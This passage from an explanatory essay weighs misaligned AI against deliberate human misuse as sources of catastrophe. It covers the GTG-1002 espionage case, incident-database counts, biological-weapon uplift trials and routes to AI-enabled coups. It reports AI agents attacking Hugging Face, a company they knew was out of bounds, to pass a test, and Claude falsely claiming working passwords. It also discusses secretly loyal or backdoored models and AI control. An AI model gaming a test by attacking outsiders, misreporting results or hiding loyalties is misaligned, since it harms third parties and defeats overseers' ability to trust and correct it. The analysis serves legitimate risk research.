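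Incidents often involve both misalignment and human error. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) borrows from a method for analysing accidents that separates an unsafe act from the conditions that made it more likely. By this method, the unsafe act in the Hugging Face incident was the agents' decision to attack a company they knew to be out of bounds, and the conditions included impossible tasks, weak isolation and missed warnings. The research model and GPT-5.6 Sol were both willing to attack, and people had many chances to prevent it, so counting the case only as misalignment or only as human error would leave out part of the explanation.

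### Deliberate misuse

Anthropic reported the best-known case of people using AI agents for a serious attack in November 2025. It said a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed with high confidence was working for the Chinese state, had used Claude's coding tool to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. Claude sometimes falsely claimed to have working passwords, so the spies had to check its results.

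Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used the same tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In both cases the AI did roughly what its users wanted, and the harm came from deliberate misuse.

GTG-1002 nevertheless resembled the breaches at Anthropic, because in both cases Claude attacked real organisations while holding a false belief that came from its instructions. The spies had deceived it into thinking it was doing defensive security work, and Anthropic's testers had mistakenly told it that its targets were fictional. A model that checked more carefully whom it was attacking would have been safer in both situations, so some work on AI behaviour reduces the danger from misuse as well as from accidents.

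It is hard to tell which kind of incident has done more damage. State spies broke into computers long before they had AI, so AI added only part of the harm from GTG-1002. Without AI, though, nobody would have attacked Hugging Face on those days for a test score. But the spies chose targets whose secrets were valuable to them, while the AI agents were mostly looking for information about a scorer that did not exist.

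### What the databases count

Comparing how common the two kinds of harm are takes a larger sample than a handful of famous cases. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports from the public and experts, provides one. A language model sorted 988 of the database's incidents by cause, labelling 560 (57%) unintentional and 416 (42%) intentional. The intent was unclear in the remaining 12.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker applies the same categories to a larger set of 1,600 incidents from the database. According to its *Incident overview*, about half were intentional, and malicious use was the largest category, followed by failures and limitations of AI systems. Its *Incident timeline* shows the intentional share rising every year from 2021 to 2025. Fraud and scams also grew as a share of incidents over that period, while failures due to a lack of capability shrank. At first glance,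 misuse seems to be overtaking accidents as the main problem.

These are counts of reported events. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which supplied the categories, counts risks described in published work. Its first edition, which Peter Slattery and colleagues published in 2024, drew 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks and classed 35% as intentional and 37% as unintentional. Those percentages reflect the concerns of people who compile lists of risks. They don't measure how often such events happen, so the tracker's percentages can't confirm or refute them.

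An incident counts as intentional if the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even without malice, and the entity pursuing the goal can be an AI. Under this definition, someone could reasonably call the Hugging Face attack intentional because the agents knew what they were doing, even though no person intended it. The claim about misaligned AI depends on whether any human wanted the outcome, and the published percentages don't separate incidents that a person intended from those that only an AI did.

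Among the more detailed categories, those closest to the two kinds of catastrophe hold at most 14 of the 988 incidents, or 1.4%. Failures and limitations of AI systems account for 261 incidents, but in 253 of these the AI was not capable or reliable enough. The other eight cover everything else in the group, including AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. Malicious use accounts for 283 incidents, of which 193 are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation and 84 are disinformation, surveillance and the like. The remaining six are cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. We can learn almost nothing from comparing eight with six, especially since a language model sorted the incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says in *How is AI harming us?* that nobody has yet completed a systematic study of how accurate the labels are.

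The database is also much better at capturing some kinds of incident than others. People who have lost money to a fake video can report it, but the two victims of the 2026 breaches whom Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed that anyone had broken in. Those breaches all came from testing, yet only 22 of the 988 incidents happened before the AI was deployed. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, but it started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure in July, so some of the apparent surge in rogue agents that summer came from more people checking. Deliberate misuse can also go undetected, because a company can detect spies who use its own service but not those who run a model on their own computers.

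### From small harms to large ones

Even a complete list of incidents would not show which source of danger is the largest, because the loss *L* in the earlier formula has been practically zero for every incident so far. The answer depends on how likely each kind of incident is to grow into something far worse.

A source of more incidents can still carry less risk of catastrophe. Suppose one source produces 100 incidents a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a catastrophe, and another produces two, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The second source carries 20 times the risk of catastrophe (about 0.2% a year against 0.01%). Nobody knows the real chances. A thousand cases of fraud would not help us estimate them, because even a much bigger fraud would not cause human extinction. Those cases would also not help us estimate the risk from biological weapons, where the evidence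 comes mostly from trials of how much AI helps people with laboratory work.

Different things kept the misuse and rogue-agent incidents from getting worse. Spies and extortionists want secrets or money, and would lose both if civilisation collapsed, so their own aims limit the damage they are likely to cause on purpose, even with better AI. For rogue agents, AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. At Hugging Face, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment for reasons the investigators could not determine, and the company shut out the rest a day later. More capable agents might get past defences like these.

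The incidents of 2026 support the fear of misaligned AI more than their modest damage suggests. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

But the agents' aims also limited them. They were trying to pass a test, and their focus on Hugging Face faded partly because they found nothing there about the scorer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this kind of goal closed-ended. Once an agent has a passing score, it gains little from taking over anything else. A takeover would require AI with more ambitious aims as well as greater skill. The incidents show that current agents will break rules and cooperate with one another to reach a goal, but they don't show that training gives agents goals that would make controlling the world worthwhile.

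## Do too few people want a global catastrophe for misuse to be the main danger?

The spies and extortionists who have used AI so far did not want to bring down civilisation, and almost nobody else does either. This supports the argument that a global catastrophe is more likely to come from misaligned AI than from misuse. A person has to want a catastrophe to cause one on purpose, whereas misaligned AI could cause one even if everyone wanted to prevent it.

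Few people want a global catastrophe, but that alone doesn't show that misaligned AI is a greater danger than misuse. The comparison also depends on how likely training is to produce AI with dangerous aims and enough power to act on them. Carlsmith at first put the probability that this would lead to catastrophe by 2070 at only about 5%. Still, if deliberate destruction is far less likely than that, misaligned AI could be the larger danger even if it isn't very likely to cause a catastrophe.

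### Who would want everyone dead?

Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilisation if they could, even if they suffered greatly for it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he suggests that even a tiny residual could be enough to cause a catastrophe if a new technology put the means of mass destruction within reach of ordinary people. The size of the residual is hard to estimate, partly because people belong to it in different degrees. One person might secretly give money to a doomsday project, while another would die for it.

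Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, explains why the residual should be small. Most terrorists have political goals that require people to be alive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Most governments have similar reasons to hold back. If North Korea's leaders are rational, they are unlikely to start an all-out nuclear war, because the resulting crop failures could weaken their control.

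Torres lists several kinds of people who lack this restraint. Apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world must end before it can be saved, and some ecoterrorists might sacrifice humanity for the biosphere. Negative utilitarians hold that morality aims to minimise suffering, and a few might conclude that a world without people would be best. Torres also includes lone killers who simply want to kill as many others as they can when they die.

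These people do not all want extinction. In a later paper, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), Torres distinguishes four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and killing everyone. Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, wanted civilisation to collapse but people to survive. Torres expects someone like him to prefer a weapon that would wreck the global economy over one that would kill everyone. Such a collapse of civilisation could still be an existential catastrophe if humanity never recovered.

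In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity. But one person could hardly do it alone today, and a group needs an ideology that persuades every member to take part. Few ideologies call for the end of the world, and even fewer call on their followers to cause it.

Terrorists also lack the means to cause a global catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman think engineered organisms are the only existing weapons that terrorists might plausibly make themselves and use to threaten humanity's survival, because a contagious disease spreads on its own. Terrorists could also try to trick governments into a nuclear war, or sabotage protection against another danger, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. Sabotaging such a mission might take little skill, but it would matter only if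 an asteroid was on its way. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term.

It also warns that advances in technology, including AI, could considerably lower the barriers. AI could weaken the point about groups in particular, because if it can do the work of a dozen scientists, someone acting alone no longer has to find a dozen who share his wish.

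Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted to cause a global catastrophe but lacked the skill. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum had to start the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After he failed to win a seat in parliament, the cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, but did not start a war.

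### What if AI supplies the skill?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives the main reply to the rarity argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argues that mass destruction takes both ability and motive, and that few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill people can carry out a school shooting but probably can't make a biological weapon. Amodei fears that AI could guide the loner through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

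If he is right, the small number of past attacks is weaker evidence of how many people want to carry one out. Many terrorists have been fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the idea that ability and motive rarely go together. Amodei answers that if an attack is difficult, the people who succeed at it must be capable, even if most people who want to attack are not. We don't see the others because they fail or never try.

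Aum shows how much skill such work has required. Seiichi Endo, one of its members, had trained in virology at Kyoto University and tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, but lacked the expertise to succeed. Aum is an awkward example for both sides because it shows that motive and relevant knowledge sometimes coincide, but Endo's knowledge was not enough.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that violent people may not use the ability that AI gives them. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims and does not suit the military fantasies that many killers have. It would also take months of patient work. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as one became widely possible, but he considers these deterrents flimsy protection. Ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and even an extremely rare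 motive only has to appear once for an attack to happen.

According to University of Cambridge research reported by The Irish Times (2026), militants of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, had used several chatbots for tasks that included designing explosive devices. This is evidence that violent groups will use AI for weapons they already understand, but it is much weaker evidence about whether any of them would want to cause a plague.

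### How a tiny share becomes a real risk

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 million people use an AI model that could help with a biological attack, and that one in a million of them is willing to carry one out. That makes ten people. If each has a 1% chance of success, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%:

$$P = 1-(1-s)^{N \times w} = 1-0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

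Here *N* is the number of users, *w* is the share who are willing, and *s* is each willing user's chance of success. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Willing people with access | Chance of success for each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| AI gives almost no help | 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| AI triples the starting chance of success | 10 | 3% | 26.3% |
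| Ten times as many people use the model | 100 | 1% | 63.4% |
| Screening stops nine in ten willing people | 1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| Defences halve the chance of success | 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |

AI mainly raises *s*, and it raises *N* as more people gain access to capable models. Both can rise without anyone becoming more malicious, so the rarity of the motive does not by itself show that the world is safe.

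Screening keeps some people who want to cause a catastrophe from getting an AI's help. Developers can vet users, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. Amodei writes that classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and he worries that competitors will save money by removing theirs. Screening does little to stop people who run an unrestricted model on their own computers.

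Other defences lower each person's chance of success even after AI has helped them. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences, but Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He wrote that the US government did not require providers to screen orders. The government has since imposed new rules on buying synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline listed by Homeland Security News Wire. Vaccines, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air could limit an outbreak, though Amodei expects them to struggle because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise the response. The research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining several, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026).

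The ten people probably wouldn't succeed or fail independently, because if one of them finds a way past a model's safeguards, the others may be able to use it too. That would make it more likely that either nobody succeeds or several people do. The chance of at least one success also grows over time. If the starting figures describe a single year and nothing changes, it is about 63% over ten years.

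But "success" here means an attack that kills a great many people, which is far short of human extinction. If only one such attack in a thousand led to an existential catastrophe, the 9.6% in the example would fall to about 0.01%. Amodei mostly writes about attacks that could kill millions, so his reply supports the claim that misuse could cause mass death much more strongly than the claim that it could end humanity's future.

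Amodei does describe one biological danger that could be existential. The molecules of living things have a particular handedness, as gloves do, and scientists might one day build "mirror life" from molecules of the opposite handedness. Existing organisms might be unable to break it down, and in the worst case it could crowd out all life on Earth. A group of scientists concluded in 2024 that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than today's might work out how to make them much sooner, and help someone do it. Misuse could therefore possibly lead to total loss, but this depends on technology nobody has yet, and scientists are still unsure what mirror life would do.

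### How much ability does AI add?

The best direct evidence comes from a trial in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet and language models (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The language models ran without safety classifiers.

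Four of the participants with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. More of the participants with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

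AI may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis they had not planned in advance pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. If the same ratios applied to a whole attack, the 9.6% in the invented example would become 13% at the central estimate and 23% at the top of the range.

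Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst case. AI has improved since the trial, and people may get better at using it. But the trial made some things easier than they would be for a terrorist, who would have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials without attracting attention. The participants' success rates would therefore be a poor guide to how often a real attack would succeed, even if the trial measured AI's effect accurately.

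Tests on a computer give a much more alarming result. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. The obvious explanation for the difference between the two studies is that AI supplies knowledge but not the practical skill that comes from handling cells and equipment, which biologists call tacit knowledge.

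That explanation may be only partly right. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations from the trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Newer models gave more accurate advice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, likewise argue that inexperience in the laboratory offers weak protection, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the first was a joint project with RAND. If they are right, the trial's disappointing results for AI are partly due to models that are now out of date. Only another laboratory trial could measure the effect of better advice on whether people finish the work.

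Developers' conclusions have been more worrying than the trial's. Amodei says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. A doubling is within the range that Hong and colleagues found and a tripling is just outside it, though the two sets of tasks may not be comparable. Amodei also wrote in January 2026 that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no specific biology training, through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

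In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts by people who may have been trying to use its models to turn pathogens into weapons. The Greek news site Enikos (2026) reported this in its summary of a *New York Times* analysis. The analysis also quoted Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, who considers the effect of current chatbots on biological risk relatively limited. According to the analysis, there is more danger from models trained directly on genetic data, which can already design viruses that do not occur in nature. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute have used such models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked.

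AI probably gives novices some help, and newer models may well give more. But the evidence is about steps towards making a virus in a laboratory. It does not show that a novice could cause an epidemic, let alone one that humanity could not survive.

### Catastrophes that need no wish for extinction

All of this is about individuals and small groups, but governments have been much better at making biological weapons. Ngo (2024) points out in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that militaries have probably built most of the worst ones. A government may build them to deter an enemy or win a war, without belonging to the apocalyptic residual, and it can usually put far more scientists and money into the work than a cult like Aum could.

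The rarity of people who want a global catastrophe therefore offers little protection against states. Much of the screening that could stop a loner is also of little use against them. Ngo expects states that build biological weapons to have capable AI whether or not developers publish their models. He adds that publishing the models might even help, because defenders could use them too. According to Enikos, Anthropic has received foreign requests about pathogens, apparently from state laboratories. These laboratories also have legitimate reasons to study disease, so the requests alone do not show that anyone was building a weapon.

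A government or company can also kill far more people than it meant to. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans into five categories, depending on whether the deaths were unintended or were intended by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. Its scenarios are stories meant to show what could happen, and it gives no probabilities.

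If someone sets out to kill only some people and nearly everyone dies as a result, Critch and Tsimerman count the case as intentional. They compare this to transferred intent in the law of homicide, under which a killer who also causes unplanned deaths is guilty of murder for those deaths too.

Two of their scenarios show how much this rule covers:

- Rival states program fleets of drones to respond automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines. Each response crosses another line, leaders find it hard to back down, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead.
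- A robotics company at war with governments releases a lethal disease and keeps the vaccine for its staff, hoping to bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails and most people die.

Nobody in either story wanted humanity to end. The rarity argument doesn't cover these cases, because it is only about people who want that outcome. The risk here depends on how many states and companies would be willing to kill on a large scale to win or survive a conflict, and there are many more examples of that in history than of doomsday cults.

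The company's attack is misuse by any reasonable standard, since people chose to release a deadly disease and the technology did what they wanted. The drone war is harder to classify. Critch and Tsimerman attribute it to states because leaders intended to kill enemies, but one could equally blame the rivalry that pushed both sides to automate their defences. Misuse looks like a larger part of the danger if we count every such war than if we count only deaths that somebody wanted.

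A count based on their taxonomy could also understate the danger from misaligned AI. To avoid counting a case twice, they put it in the first category that fits, and states come before AI. If a government ordered an AI to destroy an enemy's army and the AI went on to kill everyone for reasons of its own, the case would fall under states, even though the government never wanted most of the killing.

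Ngo would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI becomes more independent, misusing it will increasingly mean telling it to do something harmful on its own, and from then on it may act much like an AI that chose the same course itself. He proposes thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to gain power illegitimately, whoever is in charge of them. This makes sense for much of the work of detecting and stopping an attack. But it sets aside who wanted the attack, and the rarity argument depends on that. It also includes people who want to rule the world rather than destroy it, and they could be a danger even if few people want extinction.

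## Could people who seek power do the worst harm with AI that obeys them?

Few people want a global catastrophe, but that offers little protection against a takeover, because someone who wants to rule the world needs other people to stay alive. Far more people also want to rule than to destroy. A ruler can expect wealth, status, safety from enemies and the chance to impose his convictions on everyone else, and he would lose all of it if civilisation collapsed. According to *Extreme power concentration*, which Rose Hadshar wrote for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

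Far fewer people could use AI to take over the world than could misuse a chatbot, but a much larger share of them might want to. Suppose 200 people hold posts from which they could direct the most powerful AI, and one in 20 of them would seize power if they expected to succeed. That makes ten people, the same number as were willing to carry out biological attacks among the 10 million users in the earlier example. Both sets of figures are invented, but people who reach such posts are probably more ambitious than average. Screening would also be less effective against them than against a disturbed loner, because some of them would run it.

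### Why would-be rulers need other people

Large undertakings usually need many people, who can refuse to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. AI that could do their work would let a small group carry out undertakings as large without persuading anyone that its plans were acceptable.

Even a tiny coup depends on the cooperation of thousands of people who could have stopped it. 80,000 Hours gives examples of coups that needed very few people. In Dahomey, now Benin, 60 troops deposed the president in 1967, and in Ghana, ten soldiers carried out the coup of 1981. Such small forces can win because the outcome depends largely on what everyone else expects. If most officers think the plotters will succeed, they stand aside, and the plotters do succeed.

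Mature democracies almost never have coups, partly because plotters can expect soldiers and officials to resist. Obedient AI, which never refuses its principal's instructions on moral grounds, could remove this protection. A general who orders human soldiers to arrest the legislature has to worry that they will refuse, but he would not have to worry about this with obedient drones.

AI could also make a dictatorship last longer. Dictators have always needed people to work, pay taxes and police one another, which gives the population some power over them. If AI did the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings would achieve little. A dictator's death might not end his regime either, because AI could go on enforcing his values. This would be a form of lock-in, in which nobody can displace a ruling group or its values. Lock-in is the main reason to count a human takeover as an existential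 catastrophe. Most past coups were not existential catastrophes, because other countries carried on and the new rulers eventually fell.

### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power.

The simplest way AI could enable a power grab is for a government to build AI that is loyal to an office-holder and not to the law. A president could have the army's AI trained to follow his orders, and its developers might see this as ordinary military discipline. Nobody would have to hide anything until he lost an election and ordered the AI to keep him in office. By then, AI might have replaced the people in the chain of command who could have refused.

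Someone at an AI company might also train a model to have a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users but secretly serves that person. If the company used that model to help build the next one, the loyalty could pass from each model to its successor, and governments and armies could eventually deploy models that have it. Researchers have already trained models to have hidden objectives, although 80,000 Hours describes these examples as very basic and easy to detect.

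More sophisticated loyalties might be harder to find. Testers could try a model in a wide range of situations, study its internal workings, or search its training data for signs of tampering. But a company might not give them enough access. If the company was also far ahead of everyone else, outsiders might not have AI good enough to check its models. Hadshar thinks hidden loyalties might be easy to defend against, but she wouldn't bet on it.

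The third route is exclusive access to the best systems. A company that automated its own research, so that each generation of AI sped up work on the next, could pull far ahead of its rivals. Its leaders could then have millions of AI workers looking for ways to hack military systems, design weapons or win over officials. Some safeguards against terrorists could make this easier. Restricting a dangerous model to a few trusted people keeps it away from a loner who wants to cause a plague, but gives those few people an advantage over everyone else.

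All these routes depend on AI that doesn't exist yet, and the military ones also depend on armies handing much of their work to it. The 80,000 Hours profile reports that forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop by 2030. One such weapon would fall far short of an army that could control a country without human soldiers. Even a successful coup would give the plotters control of only one government, and no government today makes all the important decisions for the world. A coup in the United States or China would come closest to giving them that power if that country also led the world in AI.

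### Gaining power without a coup

Some people might gain power without seizing it. A government in a modern economy has a selfish reason to look after its citizens, because healthy and educated people produce more and pay more tax. If AI companies came to provide most of its revenue, it would have more reason to please those companies. Citizens might still vote, but they would have less to bargain with between elections, and AI might change society too quickly for elections to keep up.

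A company or country could also become richer than the rest of the world combined. Workers earn roughly half of the world's income, or about $50 trillion a year, so anyone with a monopoly on AI that could replace them might earn trillions. No company today is nearly that dominant. Walmart has the largest revenue, equal to about 0.6% of the world economy.

How long this would take depends on how fast the leader grows. Suppose a country starts with half of the world economy and grows by 20% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would reach 99% of the total in about 30 years, which gives the others a long time to copy its technology, steal it or go to war. If its economy doubled every year instead, it would take about seven years. The leader would also have to give up some of the gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading and keep its own factions together. 80,000 Hours calls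 all of these economic routes quite speculative. It adds another, in which the leader in AI claims resources in space first, but doubts that being first would bring a lasting advantage.

Control over information could help people seize power. Hadshar imagines a company, Apex AI, whose executives hold three of the nine seats on a council that oversees American AI. Apex's systems draft most of the council's proposals, assess the options and filter what the other members see. When the president wants to block a merger that would give the company even more power, economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. Eventually the executives could take over openly, but they don't need to.

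In less dramatic cases, companies might keep their work secret, or use AI to lobby each member of a legislature with arguments and offers designed for that person. It isn't clear how well such lobbying would work, since people may already be fairly good at resisting persuasion. Hadshar considers interference with information the least studied of the dangers, and thinks it probably wouldn't lead to extreme concentration of power by itself. It could still matter a great deal, because people can't resist a takeover they don't know about.

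### Whom does a secretly loyal AI serve?

An AI that is secretly loyal to a person or group is a borderline case for the claim that the worst outcomes will come from misaligned AI. If an army deployed one, the AI would behave well in tests, hide its aim and turn on its operators when they could no longer stop it, which is almost everything that people fear from misalignment. But a coup carried out this way would count against the claim, because somebody intended the AI to betray the army.

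Small changes to a scenario can change whether misuse or misalignment causes the harm. Suppose a conspirator planning a coup tries to make an AI loyal to himself, but the training goes slightly wrong and the AI becomes loyal to his government instead. After the coup, it refuses to let him resign or to let his successor hold elections. Misuse would have caused the coup, but misalignment would have made the dictatorship permanent, which nobody intended.

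Biased advice raises a similar problem. 80,000 Hours warns that AI advisers might favour the companies that made them, either because they were trained to or because nobody considered how the training might skew them. The companies' executives would gain power either way. This is misuse if they wanted the bias, but misalignment if they didn't know about it, because the AI then has an aim that nobody intended, even if it benefits them. People outside the company would see the same biased advice in both cases and might never learn which it was.

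This uncertainty makes it harder to say how much of the danger comes from misalignment, but it matters less for deciding what to do. Auditors can find an AI's hidden aims without knowing whether a conspirator put them there or they arose by accident, so work on auditing should reduce the risk of takeovers both by AI and by people.

### The alignment dilemma

Other alignment work may help conspirators. To build a secretly loyal AI, they have to make it reliably pursue the aims they choose, and better ways of doing that would help them as well as honest developers.

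Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung turn this worry into a dilemma about AI that is much better than people at all intellectual work. If developers fail to align such AI, it may take control of humanity. If they succeed, the people who control it gain power that nobody has had before and may use it to take control themselves. The second half draws on the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AI would by definition try to do whatever its operators wanted, even if they wanted to dominate everyone else.

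Conspirators need at least some alignment. They could not carry out a long plan with an AI that kept pursuing goals of its own. A simple formula shows how this affects the total risk:

$$\text{risk of takeover} = (1-a)\,t + a\,m$$

Here *a* is the chance that alignment succeeds, *t* is the chance of an AI takeover if alignment fails, and *m* is the chance of a human takeover if alignment succeeds. The table uses invented values of 40% for *t* and 10% for *m*.

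| Chance that alignment succeeds | Risk of AI takeover | Risk of human takeover | Total | Misaligned AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| 90% | 4% | 9% | 13% | 31% |

In this example, better alignment nearly halves the total risk, but human takeover becomes the larger part of what remains. So misaligned AI could be the main source of danger today but not after enough progress on alignment. Alignment is still worth having as long as *m* is smaller than *t* and a human takeover would be no worse than an AI takeover.

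Friederich gives a reason to think *m* might be large. The danger from obedient AI lasts as long as the AI does, because even well-meaning controllers may change their minds or be replaced by someone worse. A chance of only 0.5% a year would add up to about 39% over a century. But the yearly chance might not stay constant, and a society that survived the first few decades might have found better ways to keep its rulers in check.

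### Why it is a trade-off

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think developers may be able to avoid both an AI takeover and catastrophic misuse. They point out that misaligned AI might not attempt a takeover, for instance if its goals were closed-ended. Aligned AI might also be safe from misuse if it was aligned with enough people. An AI that serves only its company's executives can harm everyone else on their behalf, whereas one that gave weight to everyone whose interests matter morally would have to consider the people it might harm.

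Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough for a conspirator to rely on it. Another might be likely to seize power but useful enough before then for someone to misuse it disastrously.

They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned AI shares its principal's goals as they are now, while a dynamically aligned one updates its goals when the principal's change. Dynamic alignment is more useful to someone who wants power, because he can redirect the AI as his plans develop. Static alignment makes that harder, but it can turn into misalignment when the principal changes his mind for good reasons.

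These possibilities show that more alignment does not have to mean more misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore treat the relation as a trade-off that depends on which techniques developers use and who gets to use them. An AI trained to care about everyone might be safe in theory, but someone could use the same techniques to retrain it.

They think several influential techniques probably increase the risk of misuse. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. A second is constitutional AI, in which another model provides the feedback. Developers use both to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Training a model to be harmless works against misuse, but training it to be helpful and honest also makes it better at helping people with bad intentions. The developers of constitutional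 AI acknowledged that it could make it easier to train harmful systems.

Representation engineering raises the same concern. Researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty or power-seeking, then strengthen or weaken them. The technique can make a model more dishonest as well as more honest.

Who can misuse these techniques depends on access. Any user can try to talk a model out of its safety training. Retraining it requires a service that allows this, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internal workings. Developers can do all three, as could thieves who stole the model or a government that forced the developers to cooperate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore want safety tests to consider misuse by designers as well as users.

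They are more hopeful about research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and under deliberate attempts to manipulate it. This research need not give anyone a new way to choose the model's goals. They also recommend AI control, a set of methods for limiting the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned. Some policies could reduce both dangers, such as independent risk assessments before deployment and clear liability for the harm a model causes.

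AI control, meaning methods for using an AI safely without trusting it, may be less neutral than hoped. A conspirator who suspects that his AI is misaligned has a reason not to rely on it, because it might take power for itself once it had defeated his opponents. Control methods would remove some of that fear. Honest developers would benefit in the same way, so this isn't an argument against the methods, but it suggests that most kinds of safety research have some use to someone who wants to rule.

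Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their conclusions are speculative and that they examined only a few techniques. They don't conclude that researchers should give up on alignment, since it might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of misuse.

### Would anyone stop them?

Almost everyone would lose from a takeover, including most people who are powerful today, so anyone who tried one would have opponents. A company, for example, would face its competitors, the government, the army and foreign states, many of which would have capable AI of their own. 80,000 Hours considers this one of the main reasons for hope.

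Power may also stay distributed without a great struggle. Automating AI research might speed up progress only a little, in which case no developer would get far ahead. If companies keep competing for customers, ordinary people will have access to good models. Governments might tax the gains from automation and share them out. Ambitious people could also be less willing to attempt a takeover if they fear their AI will turn on them, though this protection would weaken as alignment improved.

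These replies are strongest if change is slow enough for people to notice it and respond. They are weaker if one group gains a large lead in secret, because its opponents would then have worse AI and less idea of what was happening. Attempts to restrain one group can also strengthen another. For example, giving the government more control over AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power, but may make it easier for a president.

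80,000 Hours ranks takeover by AI as the most pressing problem and places extreme concentration of power among the other most pressing ones. It gives no numerical estimate of the chance of such concentration, so its argument can't show that people are likelier than misaligned AI to take over. But it points out that some of the conditions that would let misaligned AI seize power would let people with obedient AI do the same. Anyone who expects AI to become powerful enough to overthrow humanity therefore has reason to worry about the people who control it as well.

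### AI that refuses to help

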